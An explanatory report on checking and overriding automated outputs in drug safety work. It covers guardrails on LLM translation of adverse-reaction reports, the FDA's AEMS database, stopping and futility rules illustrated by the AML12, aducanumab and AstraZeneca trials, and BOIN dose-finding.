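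Another limit of the name check is that it compares only which drugs appear in the two texts, not what is written about them. If the Japanese report describes a patient who stopped the blood-pressure tablet and kept taking the antibiotic, and the translation reverses the two, the case passes because both names appear in both texts. A drug that is missing from the dictionary can also disappear from the translation without setting off the check. Hakim and colleagues list misread results of stopping or restarting a drug among the never events they hadn't yet covered.

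Another guardrail is meant to flag documents that aren't case reports. It converts each document into a list of numbers representing its content and measures the distance to the most similar reports in the training data. The researchers tested it on 80 real reports and 25 other documents, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. The area under the curve was 0.80, which means that if you picked one real report and one other document at random, the other document would be farther from the training data about 80% of the time.

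That may be good enough for setting documents aside for someone to review, but it is too weak for discarding them automatically, an option Hakim and colleagues mention. A genuine report can look unlike the training data because it describes a new reaction, and those are the reports a safety department least wants to lose.

The remaining guardrail scores the model's uncertainty about each word or part of a word it writes. The score is the entropy of the model's predictions:

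H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible next piece of text. If the model gives "hepatitis" and "hepatic" 50% each, H is 1. If it gives one 97% and the other 3%, H is about 0.2. The interface highlights the most uncertain tenth of the text, with stronger colours for the top 5% and top 1%, so that a reviewer can check those parts first.

When the researchers averaged the uncertainty scores over whole cases, clinically accurate translations had higher uncertainty than inaccurate ones (adjusted p = 0.003), the reverse of what a useful score would show. Cases without drug errors also tended to have higher uncertainty than cases with them. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model was overconfident in the cases it was most likely to get wrong. Repetition may also have contributed, since the experts found repeated information in some translations and a repeated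 phrase is easy to predict.

If a department had sent reviewers only the most "uncertain" translations, it would have tended to send the better ones. Highlighting words within a report might still help, but the preprint supports that use with only one example. Anyone planning to use a confidence score to choose what people read should first check, on a few hundred labelled cases, that low confidence goes with error. The name check is easier to trust because a drug name can be confirmed in a dictionary. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a 2026 systematic review, similarly finds that narrow tasks with a reference standard are closer to practical use than autonomous safety reasoning.

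### When the experts disagree as well

In the extraction test by Wu and colleagues, BioBERT beat Llama-4 by 0.54 to 0.42 on FDA drug reports. The gap was wider on vaccine reports, at 0.53 to 0.31.

Even the better scores look poor, but the scoring was strict about where each phrase begins and ends, so marking "liver failure" where the annotator had marked "acute liver failure" could count as an error. The test set for drugs contained only about 160 reports. Llama-4 gave wrong text positions, marked phrases that were too long or too short, and confused the labels, while BioBERT made fewer spurious findings. A single average doesn't show which concepts a model misses, so a safety department should ask for separate results on deaths, hospital stays and suspect drugs.

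The evidence that a language model was overconfident about causality is even more limited. It comes from a pilot whose results Wu and colleagues call preliminary, and they don't report the number of cases. The model and the human reviewers mostly agreed on clear cases, so the pilot suggests that overrides will typically involve a physician changing an ambiguous case from "assessable" to "unassessable".

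Asking another expert, the usual way to check whether she was right to do so, is unreliable. The rate of full agreement among human adjudicators was 61%, a figure Wu and colleagues take from 2017 work by Han and colleagues.

Suppose three experts judge every case, agree completely in 61% and split two to one in the other 39%. Two of them picked at random would then disagree in 26% of all cases. An auditor who checks each override against one colleague's opinion would call about a quarter of the overrides wrong, even if every reviewer was competent and careful. The real figure would probably be higher, because people tend to override the model in ambiguous cases, where experts disagree most.

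If a physician overrides the model in a case that would split the panel, one or two of the three experts would have agreed with the model. Both answers are then defensible, so counting the override as a model error would make the model look worse than it is.

An auditor can do better by separating facts from judgement. Someone can usually look up whether the patient was admitted to hospital, or took the antibiotic before the jaundice appeared. An override that gets such a fact wrong is an error, however experienced the reviewer. For the causality judgement itself, the auditor could ask a panel to assess the case without seeing the earlier verdicts, and count the override as an error only if the whole panel disagrees with it. If the panel splits, the auditor should record the case as "disputed".

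Wu and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty that comes from randomness in the data from uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. This distinction can determine the reviewer's next step. If nobody measured the patient's liver enzymes, a better model won't help and she should write to the hospital. If the report is complete but involves an unfamiliar drug, she should find a specialist. Explanations generated by the software have limited promise. They may increase clinicians' trust in a system, but they often give clinicians more to work through and don't always match medical reasoning.

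Published guidance offers little help in setting a pass mark. Ohta, Ota and Ohta (2026), in *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, found that existing documents rarely specify what information these tools need, how good the data must be or how to manage the risks. Their evidence review had identified 196 articles to read in full, and they expected to submit it for publication by the end of December 2026.

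### The FDA's Adverse Event Monitoring System

The FDA now relies on this kind of software nationally in the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a merged database it launched on 11 March 2026. The old databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and the FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

The FDA says the system uses AI for redaction, which removes details that could identify a patient, and digitisation, which turns documents into data. The vendor, ThinkTrends, describes a bigger role. It says its agents take in emailed forms, scanned PDFs and handwritten reports, extract and standardise the information, classify and code it, and convert it into the structure regulators use. Fox News' *FDA launches new AI-powered system to track drug and vaccine side effects* likewise reported that AI helps with data entry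 and coding events.

When software processes a report in several steps, the whole chain needs checking as well as each step. With a handwritten form, for example, the software has to read the handwriting, find the drug and the event, choose the codes and build the record. If each of those four steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the finished record is right only 92% of the time. Later steps may not catch an earlier mistake, such as a dose of 15 mg misread as 75 mg or a child's age of 8 misread as 80, because the wrong value is still valid.

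According to FDA documents, staff in the agency's drug and biologics centres review the results later in the process. They regularly examine the database, enter potential signals in a tracking system and evaluate them. An evaluation can lead to no action, new labelling, a programme to manage the risk, more data collection or removal of the product from the market. A physician evaluating a signal may well notice a report with the wrong code, but she is much less likely to notice that a report is missing because it was coded under another term.

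Neither the FDA's main pages on AEMS nor ThinkTrends' announcement describes a human check on what the software extracts or codes, or gives an error rate. The agency may well have such checks internally, but outsiders can't assess them.

The FDA's broader assurances about AI don't cover errors in processing individual reports. In December 2025 the agency gave all its employees access to agentic tools and described human oversight as one of the built-in guidelines. It told the news outlet Stat that these agents would not make regulatory decisions or replace human judgement, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA doubles down on its push into AI*. Those tools are separate from AEMS, and a wrong code on a scanned form can affect the evidence long before anyone makes a regulatory decision.

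The FDA warns users that the reports are unverified and that some are duplicates or incomplete. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard* criticises the agency for launching the public tool without explaining such limits well enough or holding a formal comment period. The dashboard doesn't calculate disproportionality, so outside researchers have to remove the duplicates and calculate it themselves. Real-time publication gives these researchers, and the companies and doctors who sent the reports, a chance to spot errors sooner. But people who sent a report can correct its record only if they look it up, and few will check how the database coded their form.

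If the agents handled even a tenth of the roughly 6 million reports the FDA receives each year, a 1% error rate would affect 6,000 reports a year. The agency could draw separate random samples of handwritten, scanned and emailed reports, have people compare each record with the original, and publish the results beside the dashboard. Checking 300 reports of each type would take 150 hours at ten minutes a report.

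## Departing from a statistical stopping rule in a clinical trial

A stopping boundary is much simpler than the software that processes case reports. Statisticians write the formula before the first patient enrols, anyone with the data can recalculate the result, and the data monitoring committee knows exactly which output it is accepting or overriding. The effect of an override on the trial is harder to see. Some overrides make a false result more likely, while others keep the statistics valid but leave patients worse off.

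### Why repeated looks need a boundary

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with standard care, and the drug has no effect on deaths. If the statisticians analyse the deaths once, at the end, and count any p-value below 0.05 as significant, they will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. A committee responsible for patients' safety can't wait that long. But if it looks at the data five times at equal intervals and applies the same 0.05 each time, the chance of at least one false finding rises to about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%. (Five separate trials would give 23%. The figure is lower here because each look includes all the earlier patients.)

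A boundary keeps the total at 5% by demanding stronger evidence at the early looks. Statisticians usually express that evidence as a z-value, which is the difference between the treatment arms divided by its standard error. A single test at 0.05 requires a z of 1.96. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a common choice, requires the following at look k of five:

z = 2.04 × √(5 ÷ k)

| Look | Share of the data | z required | Equivalent p-value |
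|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The first limit is so high that almost no result crosses it, which allows the last limit to be only slightly stricter than that of an ordinary test.

In an invented trial with 400 patients in each arm at the second look, 60 have died on standard care and 36 on the new drug. The z-value is 2.61, which would be convincing in a single test (p = 0.009) but is well short of the stopping boundary of 3.23, so the trial continues as planned. At the third look, with 600 patients in each arm, the deaths are 90 and 60. The z-value is now 2.62 and the boundary is 2.63. If one of the 60 deaths on the new drug were a recording error, the z-value would be 2.71 and the result would cross the boundary. A committee should know how many deaths separate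 the result from the boundary before treating the boundary as decisive.

Committees rarely meet at exactly the planned points, so many trials use an alpha-spending function, a formula that recalculates the limit from the amount of data available. In the trials of the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, the first analysis was due after 53 infections among people given two standard doses. Infections in the UK rose so fast in October 2020 that there were 98 by the time the statisticians locked the data. *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2* (Voysey, Clemens and colleagues, 2021) reported that the function then set the significance level for that analysis at 4.16%.

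A simpler alternative, the Haybittle–Peto rule, uses the same very strict limit at every interim analysis. Some trials set it at p below 0.001 and others at three standard errors, which is looser (p of about 0.003).

### Conditional power

A committee may also want to stop a trial because the drug looks unlikely to work, which statisticians call futility. The usual measure is conditional power, the chance that the finished trial will reach statistical significance, given the results so far and an assumed effect in the data still to come. If a share t of the data is in and the current z-value is z, then

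conditional power = Φ[(z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) ÷ √(1 − t)]

Φ converts a z-value into a probability using the normal distribution. θ is the z-value that the completed trial would produce on average if the assumed effect were real. In a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the effect its designers hope for, θ for that effect is 3.24.

The assumption matters a great deal. *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab* (Gallo and Roychoudhury, 2023) describes a trial designed to detect a difference of 10 units. Halfway through, the estimate is only 5, with a 95% confidence interval of −3.5 to 13.5. Putting those figures into the formula gives three very different answers.

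| Assumed effect in the remaining patients | θ | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 5 units, as in the data so far | 1.62 | 32% |
| 10 units, as the designers hoped | 3.24 | 75% |

A futility limit of "20%" therefore has no meaning until the plan specifies the assumed effect. If the plan uses the interim estimate, this trial would fall below 20% whenever the halfway result was under about 4.2 units. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculate that a drug that works exactly as well as hoped would fall below the limit 9.2% of the time. They call such a limit aggressive and wouldn't often recommend it.

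### What each departure costs

| Departure from the plan | Chance of a false claim of benefit | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing past a benefit boundary | No higher than planned | Patients in the comparison group |
| Claiming benefit before reaching the boundary | Higher | Future patients who get a useless drug |
| Continuing past a non-binding futility limit | No higher than planned | Patients taking a drug that probably won't work |
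| Continuing past a binding futility limit | Higher | The same patients, and future ones |
| Stopping for harm without crossing a limit | No higher than planned | Future patients, if the drug was good |

Continuing a trial past a benefit boundary doesn't raise the false positive rate above 5%, because that figure already includes every trial of a useless drug that would cross the boundary at some point. But if the drug works, continuing means that more patients go without it. If the true death rates in the invented trial were 15% and 10%, recruiting another 200 patients to each arm before the next look would mean about ten more deaths in the comparison group than if those patients had received the drug. *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees* (Ashby and Machin, 1993) describes this as a potential conflict between the patients about to enter the trial and the wider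 interest in a reasonably definitive answer.

The wider interest is real because trials stopped early for benefit tend to exaggerate that benefit. At the second look in the invented trial, the drug would have to lower the death rate by about 7.4 percentage points to cross the boundary. If the true reduction were 5 points, every trial that stopped there would overstate the benefit by about 48% or more. *Issues in applying multi-arm multi-stage methodology to a clinical trial*, a paper from the large British prostate cancer trial STAMPEDE, warns that many early stops for benefit seem to happen when the results are at a random high. STAMPEDE set no formal boundary for benefit. Its principle was to report early only if the result would convince both people who had favoured the treatment and people who had doubted it.

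Stopping boundaries for benefit exist mainly to prevent a trial from claiming benefit before its results cross them. If a committee would accept p below 0.05 at any of five looks, the false positive rate is 14%, even if its charter specifies a lower one. The committee may still have good reasons to stop before the boundary is crossed, such as decisive results from another trial, but the sponsor then can't present the p-value as though the trial had followed its planned stopping rule.

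Futility limits are either binding or non-binding. When a limit is binding, the statisticians assume the committee will obey it. Some ineffective drugs that would have passed the final test by chance will then stop early, so the statisticians can relax that test and keep the same error rate. Take a trial that allows a 2.5% chance of falsely finding benefit (half of the usual 5%, which covers errors in both directions). With a binding limit at a z-value of 0.97 halfway through the trial, the z-value required at the end can drop from 1.96 to about 1.86. If the committee ignores the limit and the statisticians still use the relaxed test, the chance of a false finding rises to about 3.1%. With a non-binding limit, the final requirement stays at 1.96, and the committee can continue the trial without pushing the chance of a false finding above 2.5%. Gallo and Roychoudhury say non-binding limits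 are quite common, and they seem the better default for any committee expected to use judgement.

Limits for harm are usually looser than limits for benefit. *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* gives the committee's criterion in ART, a trial of a more forceful way of ventilating damaged lungs, as increased mortality at p below 0.01. A common limit for benefit is p below 0.001. With 600 patients in each arm and mortality around 12%, the 0.01 limit requires about 30 extra deaths in one arm, and the 0.001 limit requires about 38.

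Those eight deaths are the main argument for the looser limit. A committee doesn't need the strong proof that doctors need to adopt a new treatment in order to stop giving it to volunteers, and stopping for harm can't produce a false claim that the drug works. However, a looser limit will occasionally end the trial of a good drug by chance. The argument is weaker when both arms receive established treatments. TRISS, which compared two policies for transfusing patients with septic shock, used a stopping limit of p below 0.001 for a difference in either direction.

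### The large early benefit in AML12

In AML12, a British trial of chemotherapy for acute myeloid leukaemia, researchers for the Medical Research Council compared five courses of treatment with four. The committee reviewed the results twice in 1998, and both times the fifth course appeared to greatly reduce deaths. *Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* (2003) reports that the hazard ratio, which compares death rates in the two groups, was 0.47 at one review (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.77, p = 0.003) and 0.55 at the other (0.38 to 0.80, p = 0.002).

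The committee let the comparison continue, mainly because its members didn't believe that one more course could cut deaths by about half. They were right to doubt it, since the hazard ratio was 1.09 (0.87 to 1.37) once the comparison included 1,078 patients. For the ratio to rise that far, later deaths must have been more frequent in the five-course group. Investigators looked for a clinical explanation, such as a change in the type of patient, found none and attributed the early benefit to chance. Burnett, Hills and colleagues later concluded in *Attempts to optimize induction and consolidation treatment in acute myeloid leukemia* that four courses were adequate and that a fifth might harm older patients. If the committee had stopped the comparison in 1998, doctors might have given a toxic and useless extra course for years.

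A committee can turn this kind of doubt into a calculation. Suppose its members had agreed beforehand that the true hazard ratio was 95% likely to lie between 0.70 and 1.43. Combining that belief with the second 1998 result gives an estimate of about 0.75, with a range of 0.58 to 0.97. A sceptic would still have leaned towards some benefit, though a far smaller one, with good reason to want more data. The committee has to write this belief down before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it could dismiss any unwelcome finding, including one of harm, as "too large to be plausible".

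*Be sceptical about unexpected large apparent treatment effects* concludes that trials shouldn't use fixed stopping rules based on a predetermined p-value. The numbers support a narrower conclusion, because some fixed rules would not have stopped this trial. The width of the confidence intervals implies roughly 65 deaths at the first review and 110 at the second, against about 300 in the later analysis. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have required z-values of about 4.4 and 3.3 at those two reviews, and the observed values were about 3.0 and 3.1. A limit of p below 0.001 would not have stopped the trial either, while a limit of three standard errors would have been borderline.

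AML12 is good evidence against stopping early at p = 0.002, but weaker evidence that a committee does better than a strict boundary, because a strict boundary would have led to the same decision. There is also a selection problem, because a committee that was proved right has much more reason to publish its decision than one that continued a trial when the benefit was real.

### Aducanumab and the futility limit nobody overrode

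In 2015 Biogen began two identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, of aducanumab, an antibody meant to clear the amyloid deposits of Alzheimer's disease. The trials compared a low and a high dose with placebo in 3,285 patients. The main measure was the change over 78 weeks on an 18-point scale of cognition and daily function. *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues, 2022) describes the futility rule, under which both trials would count as futile if conditional power was below 20% for each dose in each trial. To predict the remaining results, the statisticians assumed that the drug's effect on future patients in both trials would be the average of the two trials' effects.

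By 26 December 2018, the cutoff for the interim data, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE and 15% more in ENGAGE. Conditional power for the high dose was 12% in EMERGE and 0% in ENGAGE. The committee recommended stopping, and Biogen ended both trials on 21 March 2019.

EMERGE's conditional power was only 12% largely because the calculation averaged the trends in the two trials. The mean of an 18% benefit and a 15% detriment is close to zero, so the remaining EMERGE patients were projected to gain almost nothing. A rough reconstruction reproduces the 12% if the analysis took place exactly halfway through and the interim z-value was 1.5. Based on EMERGE's own trend, conditional power was 59%, and the trials wouldn't have met the futility rule.

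More results had come in by March, before anyone outside knew the trials were ending. The final dataset had 65.2% more observations. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points, or 22%, less than those on placebo (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.69, p = 0.012). In ENGAGE there was no benefit, with a difference of 0.03 points in favour of placebo.

Budd Haeberlein and colleagues, many of them Biogen employees, explain that the rule relied on the drug's effect being similar in the two trials and constant over time, and that both assumptions failed. In 2017 Biogen had raised the target dose from 6 to 10 mg/kg for high-dose patients with a particular gene variant, which about two-thirds of participants carried. The change reached more patients in EMERGE because that trial had enrolled more slowly. Nobody checked the assumptions at the time of the futility analysis.

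Gallo and Roychoudhury show how much the first assumption matters. If a drug works as hoped in both trials, averaging lowers the chance of wrongly hitting the 20% limit from 9.2% to 4.6% in each. If it works in one and does nothing in the other, the chance for the successful trial rises to 17%. They think the gap between EMERGE and ENGAGE was the kind of anomaly that could justify continuing, at least until a later analysis. Recruitment had ended in July 2018, so the last patients would have finished 78 weeks around January 2020, only about ten months after the trials stopped.

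Running the trials for ten more months would still have put patients at risk. About 35% of high-dose patients developed a type of brain swelling, though most of them had no symptoms. ENGAGE's poor result was also a legitimate reason to suspect that EMERGE's good result was due to chance. Gallo and Roychoudhury don't say whether the committee was wrong, because they don't know everything it saw.

The later data also leave it unclear whether the drug works. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* reports that the FDA's clinical reviewers found EMERGE persuasive, while its statistical reviewers doubted the trial's design and data quality. The agency's outside advisers voted 10 to 0 against, with one abstention, but the FDA granted accelerated approval on 7 June 2021 (Emerson, 2022, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease*). Biogen abandoned the drug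 in 2024. Completing the trials would at least have given reviewers more data.

The committee and then the company each had a chance to depart from the limit, and neither did. As far as the published accounts show, nothing prompted them to ask whether the formula still applied. A charter could prompt that question with little extra work by requiring the statistician to calculate conditional power under at least two assumptions. If one result is 12% and the other 59%, the limit no longer clearly indicates whether to stop, and the committee has to discuss why.

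Some researchers drew a more drastic conclusion, including Paul Aisen, who helped write up the two trials and has called futility analyses in Alzheimer's disease a "risky business". Gallo and Roychoudhury reply that a trial without a futility analysis would have to continue however bad its results were, exposing patients to side effects without benefit. Their argument is stronger, at least for long trials of drugs with serious side effects. The problem in 2019 was how people applied the limit.

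### Pausing the AstraZeneca vaccine trials over individual illnesses

On 6 September 2020, Oxford and AstraZeneca stopped giving their COVID-19 vaccine in every trial worldwide, although no result had crossed a statistical stopping boundary. The University of Oxford's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020) calls this a voluntary pause, triggered by a standard review process, so that an independent committee could examine safety data. Routine follow-up appointments continued.

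The concern was transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord that can cause paralysis. *Acute Transverse Myelitis (ATM)*, a clinical review, describes three cases from the trials. One participant fell ill 14 days after a second dose of the vaccine, and the assessors considered a link possible. Another fell ill 10 days after a first dose, and that case also looked possibly related until tests revealed previously undiagnosed multiple sclerosis. The third fell ill 68 days after receiving the control vaccine. The review attributes the halting of the trials to all three cases, while *Neurological complications after first dose of COVID-19 vaccines and SARS-CoV-2 infection* attributes two pauses to the two cases in the vaccine group.

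A stopping boundary would have been useless here, because two cases against one is no evidence of a difference. At first, the cases look more alarming when compared with the usual rate of transverse myelitis, which affects only a few people in a million each year. The trials eventually reported about 6,200 person-years of safety follow-up, roughly half of it in vaccinated people. At four cases per million person-years, the vaccine group would be expected to have about 0.012 cases.

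Nobody had singled out transverse myelitis in advance. If 200 illnesses are equally rare and frightening, about 2.5 cases among them would be expected by chance. Trial doctors also look harder for illness than ordinary doctors do. Statistics therefore couldn't distinguish a vaccine injury from bad luck. The answer had to come from scans, laboratory tests and the patient's history, and the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was stronger evidence than any p-value the committee could have calculated.

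The UK trials restarted within a week. AstraZeneca's *COVID-19 vaccine AZD1222 clinical trials resumed in the UK* reports that the UK committee recommended resuming and the national regulator confirmed that it was safe. The FDA reviewed the safety data from all the trials and allowed the US trial to restart on 23 October, 47 days after the pause began. Both regulators reached the same conclusion, and nothing in the public record shows that the FDA's extra weeks of review protected anyone. Those weeks delayed a trial that was to enrol 30,000 people during a pandemic, but the FDA could not have known at the start that it would find no reason to keep the trial paused.

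The pause shows that people can act on a single case that no formula would flag, and can reverse the decision once they know more. It is not evidence that the vaccine would have harmed anyone if the trials had continued. Close attention to individual cases also did not protect against harms too rare to appear in the trials. The same vaccine turned out to increase the risk of a rare clot in the veins of the brain, and several countries restricted its use. If the risk of such a reaction were 1 in 50,000, there would be a 79% chance of no cases in a trial that vaccinated 12,000 people.

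The trials also did not stop for benefit, but this time the decision was planned. At the interim analysis, the vaccine's efficacy was 70.4%, and the lower confidence limit of 54.8% was far above the required 20%. Voysey and colleagues explain that the plan didn't treat evidence of efficacy as a reason to stop, so the trials kept collecting data. It is better to decide this beforehand than in the meeting, when members already know which answer they would be giving up.

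### From the closed report to the recommendation

Before there are any results, the committee's charter should state when the committee will review the data, which stopping boundary applies, whether each futility limit is binding, how members vote and who receives the recommendation. Members can also review the report tables while they are still empty. The aducanumab committee received the planned futility methods for review in advance, and that was a good time to ask what would happen if the two trials disagreed.

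Before each meeting, the independent statistician fixes a cut-off date and prepares two reports. The sponsor can see the open report, which combines the arms, but only the committee and the statistician can see the closed report, which gives results by arm. In KD-CAAP, a trial of steroids for children with Kawasaki disease, the committee receives data on recruitment, baseline characteristics, adherence, safety and efficacy, along with findings from other studies, according to *Multi-centre, randomised, open-label, blinded endpoint assessed, trial of corticosteroids plus intravenous immunoglobulin*. Some closed reports label the arms A and B, which is a poor idea unless members can find out immediately which is which, because the same imbalance calls for different stopping limits depending on whether it favours the new drug.

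The sponsor or investigators usually attend the start of the meeting to discuss recruitment and data quality, then leave before the closed session. The VIGOR trial showed that having a sponsor's employee in the closed session can cast doubt on whatever the committee decides.

The committee should check the data before it looks at the boundary. Suppose that at the invented trial's third look, the closed report lists 90 deaths on standard care and 59 on the new drug. The z-value is 2.71, above the limit of 2.63. The statistician mentions that sites have telephoned in another 14 deaths, five on standard care and nine on the new drug, which occurred before the cut-off but aren't in the database yet. Adding them brings the totals to 95 and 68 and lowers the z-value to 2.27, so the result no longer crosses the boundary.

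Including those deaths is legitimate because they meet the trial's definition and happened in time. Leaving them out to keep the result past the stopping boundary would be much harder to defend. The committee should also check for missing reports when a result falls just short of a limit for harm, because missing reports can hide a danger as easily as exaggerate a benefit.

The committee then considers questions that the formula leaves out. Gallo and Roychoudhury suggest checking whether the type of patient has changed during the trial, whether secondary measures agree with the primary one, whether the arms differ in an important risk factor, and whether one subgroup is responding differently. A committee that asks enough of these questions can find a reason to ignore any boundary. It helps if each member writes down a provisional recommendation, with reasons, before the discussion starts.

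Besides stopping or continuing a trial, a committee can request another analysis, meet again in six weeks, or close one arm. *Transfusion requirements in septic shock (TRISS) trial* describes a protocol with an intermediate step. If the interim analysis of the first 500 patients crossed the limit, the trial would pause enrolment and the statisticians would repeat the analysis, including patients who had joined in the meantime. The committee would recommend stopping if the result crossed the limit again. This guards against stopping because of a chance extreme result, and no new patients enter the trial while the committee waits.

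Other trials leave more to judgement. In I'M WOMAN, a trial of tranexamic acid to prevent bleeding after childbirth, the monitoring committee reveals results to the steering committee only if the evidence is beyond reasonable doubt and likely to change what doctors prescribe. The protocol, *Tranexamic acid by the intramuscular or intravenous route*, requires a difference of at least three standard errors but states that no purely mathematical rule can define proof. H-PRIME, a sickle cell trial described in *Hydroxyurea*, has a similar threshold and leaves the final decision to its steering committee.

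The recommendation should be short. The sponsor learns nothing about the results from "continue without change", but may learn a good deal from "continue, but monitor liver function more closely". If patients' safety requires the more detailed recommendation, the committee should send it, even though the sponsor may then infer some of the results.

When a committee continues past a boundary, it can't explain why to the sponsor without revealing that a result crossed it, so an outside auditor can't tell the override from an uneventful meeting. The reasons have to go into closed minutes, which stay sealed until the trial ends. KD-CAAP's protocol requires the committee to record its reasons for disregarding a stopping guideline. For the invented trial, the entry might read: "Third look, z = 2.71, limit 2.63. Fourteen late deaths reduce z to 2.27. Continue recruitment. Repeat the analysis in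 six weeks with all deaths confirmed." The statistician should keep both versions of the data with this entry.

### Guidance on committees and adaptive trials

FDA rules require a monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who can't give consent, though the agency recommends committees more widely. The current guidance dates from March 2006. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is a draft that will replace it when final, as Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains. The draft is not in effect, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. Advarra, which sells services to trial sponsors, advises them to update their charters anyway. A charter written now can borrow from the draft.

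In adaptive trials, interim results change features such as the sample size or the number of arms, so a committee has more automated outputs to accept or refuse. Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reported that the FDA's final guidance on these trials, from November 2019, allows a committee's recommendations to deviate from the planned algorithm. Regulators and industry are preparing an international guideline, E20, through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). ICH endorsed a draft for consultation on 25 June 2025, and the FDA published it that September, marked "not for implementation", according to FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025).

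*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies and European industry groups broadly welcomed the draft but objected that sponsors would have to justify an adaptive design more fully than a conventional one. Their complaint is understandable, but some extra justification seems fair. The more decisions a sponsor hands to an algorithm, the more assumptions the committee has to check at each look, and two unchecked assumptions caused problems in the aducanumab trials.

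## Overriding automated dosing and site checks during a trial

A data monitoring committee may see a trial's results only two or three times a year. Between meetings, formulas and software produce recommendations on smaller decisions, such as which dose the next three patients should receive or which hospital a monitor should call. People who override these recommendations often have data from very few patients. In a blinded trial, they can also reveal who is taking the drug by acting on what they know.

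### How a dosing rule picks the next dose

Doctors usually use the first trial of a cancer drug to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. They give a low dose to a few patients and count the dose-limiting toxicities, which are side effects that the protocol defines as too severe. They then raise, keep or lower the dose for the next few patients. In the Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design, that choice depends on the share of patients at the current dose who have had such a toxicity. For a target toxicity rate of 30%, *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial* gives limits of 23.6% and 35.8%. The team raises the dose if the observed rate is at or below the lower limit, lowers it if the rate is at or above the upper limit, and otherwise keeps it the same.

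The limits come from comparing the target with two other rates, one clearly too low and one clearly too high. As *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* explains, BOIN sets them to minimise the probability of a wrong move between doses. Designers commonly use 0.6 and 1.4 times the target, which here means 18% and 42%. The lower limit is the observed rate that fits a true rate of 18% exactly as well as it fits 30%:

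lower limit = ln(0.82 ÷ 0.70) ÷ ln[(0.30 × 0.82) ÷ (0.18 × 0.70)] = 0.236

The same calculation with 42% in place of 18% gives the upper limit. The team can therefore print the whole rule as a table of toxicity counts before the first patient arrives. The last column comes from a separate exclusion rule.

| Patients treated at this dose | Raise | Keep | Reduce | Reduce and bar this dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
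| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
| 9 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |

The recommendation depends heavily on the target toxicity rate, which people choose. *A Phase I Trial of Low-Dose Gemcitabine Combined with ATR Inhibitor Elimusertib* used a target of 25%, with limits for changing the dose of 0.197 and 0.298. One toxicity in three patients would therefore mean reducing the dose in that trial, but keeping it in a trial with a 30% target. The elimusertib trial began with an older rule, but the first patients had so much toxicity that the researchers amended the protocol, cut the elimusertib dose from 40 to 20 mg and switched to the Bayesian design.

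### Why a committee might refuse to raise the dose

In a trial with a 30% toxicity target, BOIN recommends a higher dose after one toxicity in six patients, an observed rate of 16.7%. The safety committee, which in an early trial usually consists of the investigators and the sponsor's physicians, has good reasons to hesitate. If every true rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 33% chance that the current dose already exceeds the target. A dose that causes toxicity in 40% of patients would produce one toxicity or none in six patients about 23% of the time.

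Seeing no toxicity in six patients is weak evidence that a dose is safe. *Tolerability of concurrent external beam radiotherapy and [177Lu]Lu-PSMA-617 for node-positive prostate cancer* describes a BOIN trial that can end at its top dose with that result. The 95% confidence interval for the toxicity rate would still extend to 46%.

The committee could treat three more patients at the same dose before deciding. If the true rate is 40%, there is about a 35% chance that the total will reach at least three in nine, which would block the increase. If the true rate is 15%, that chance is only 6%. The delay therefore catches some dangerous doses and seldom holds back a good one, but it takes a few weeks and puts three patients on a dose that may be too weak.

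The formula also doesn't account for the kind of toxicity, so one case of fatal liver failure counts the same as one severe rash. Side effects that don't meet the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity don't count, even if they make the treatment impossible to continue. In *Dalpiciclib plus chidamide in HR + /HER2−advanced breast cancer*, one of four patients (25%) on the highest dose had a dose-limiting toxicity. This was just below the trial's escalation threshold of 26%, but side effects had led all four patients to interrupt treatment within two cycles. By the end, the researchers had treated 12 patients at the next dose down and only four at the highest.

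Timing can matter as much. Suppose the protocol counts toxicities for four weeks, and two of the six patients are only one week in. Counting each of them as a quarter of a patient gives one toxicity in 4.5 patients, or 0.222, which is just low enough to allow a dose increase. If those two had started three days ago, the rate would be about 0.237 and the dose would stay the same. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* describes a version of BOIN that formally includes the patients' total follow-up time in the decision. A committee using the ordinary version should wait until all six patients complete the four weeks.

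### Barring a dose, and overrides in each direction

The exclusion rule asks how likely it is that the true toxicity rate is above 30%. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After three toxicities in three patients, the probability density of the true rate p is 4p³, so

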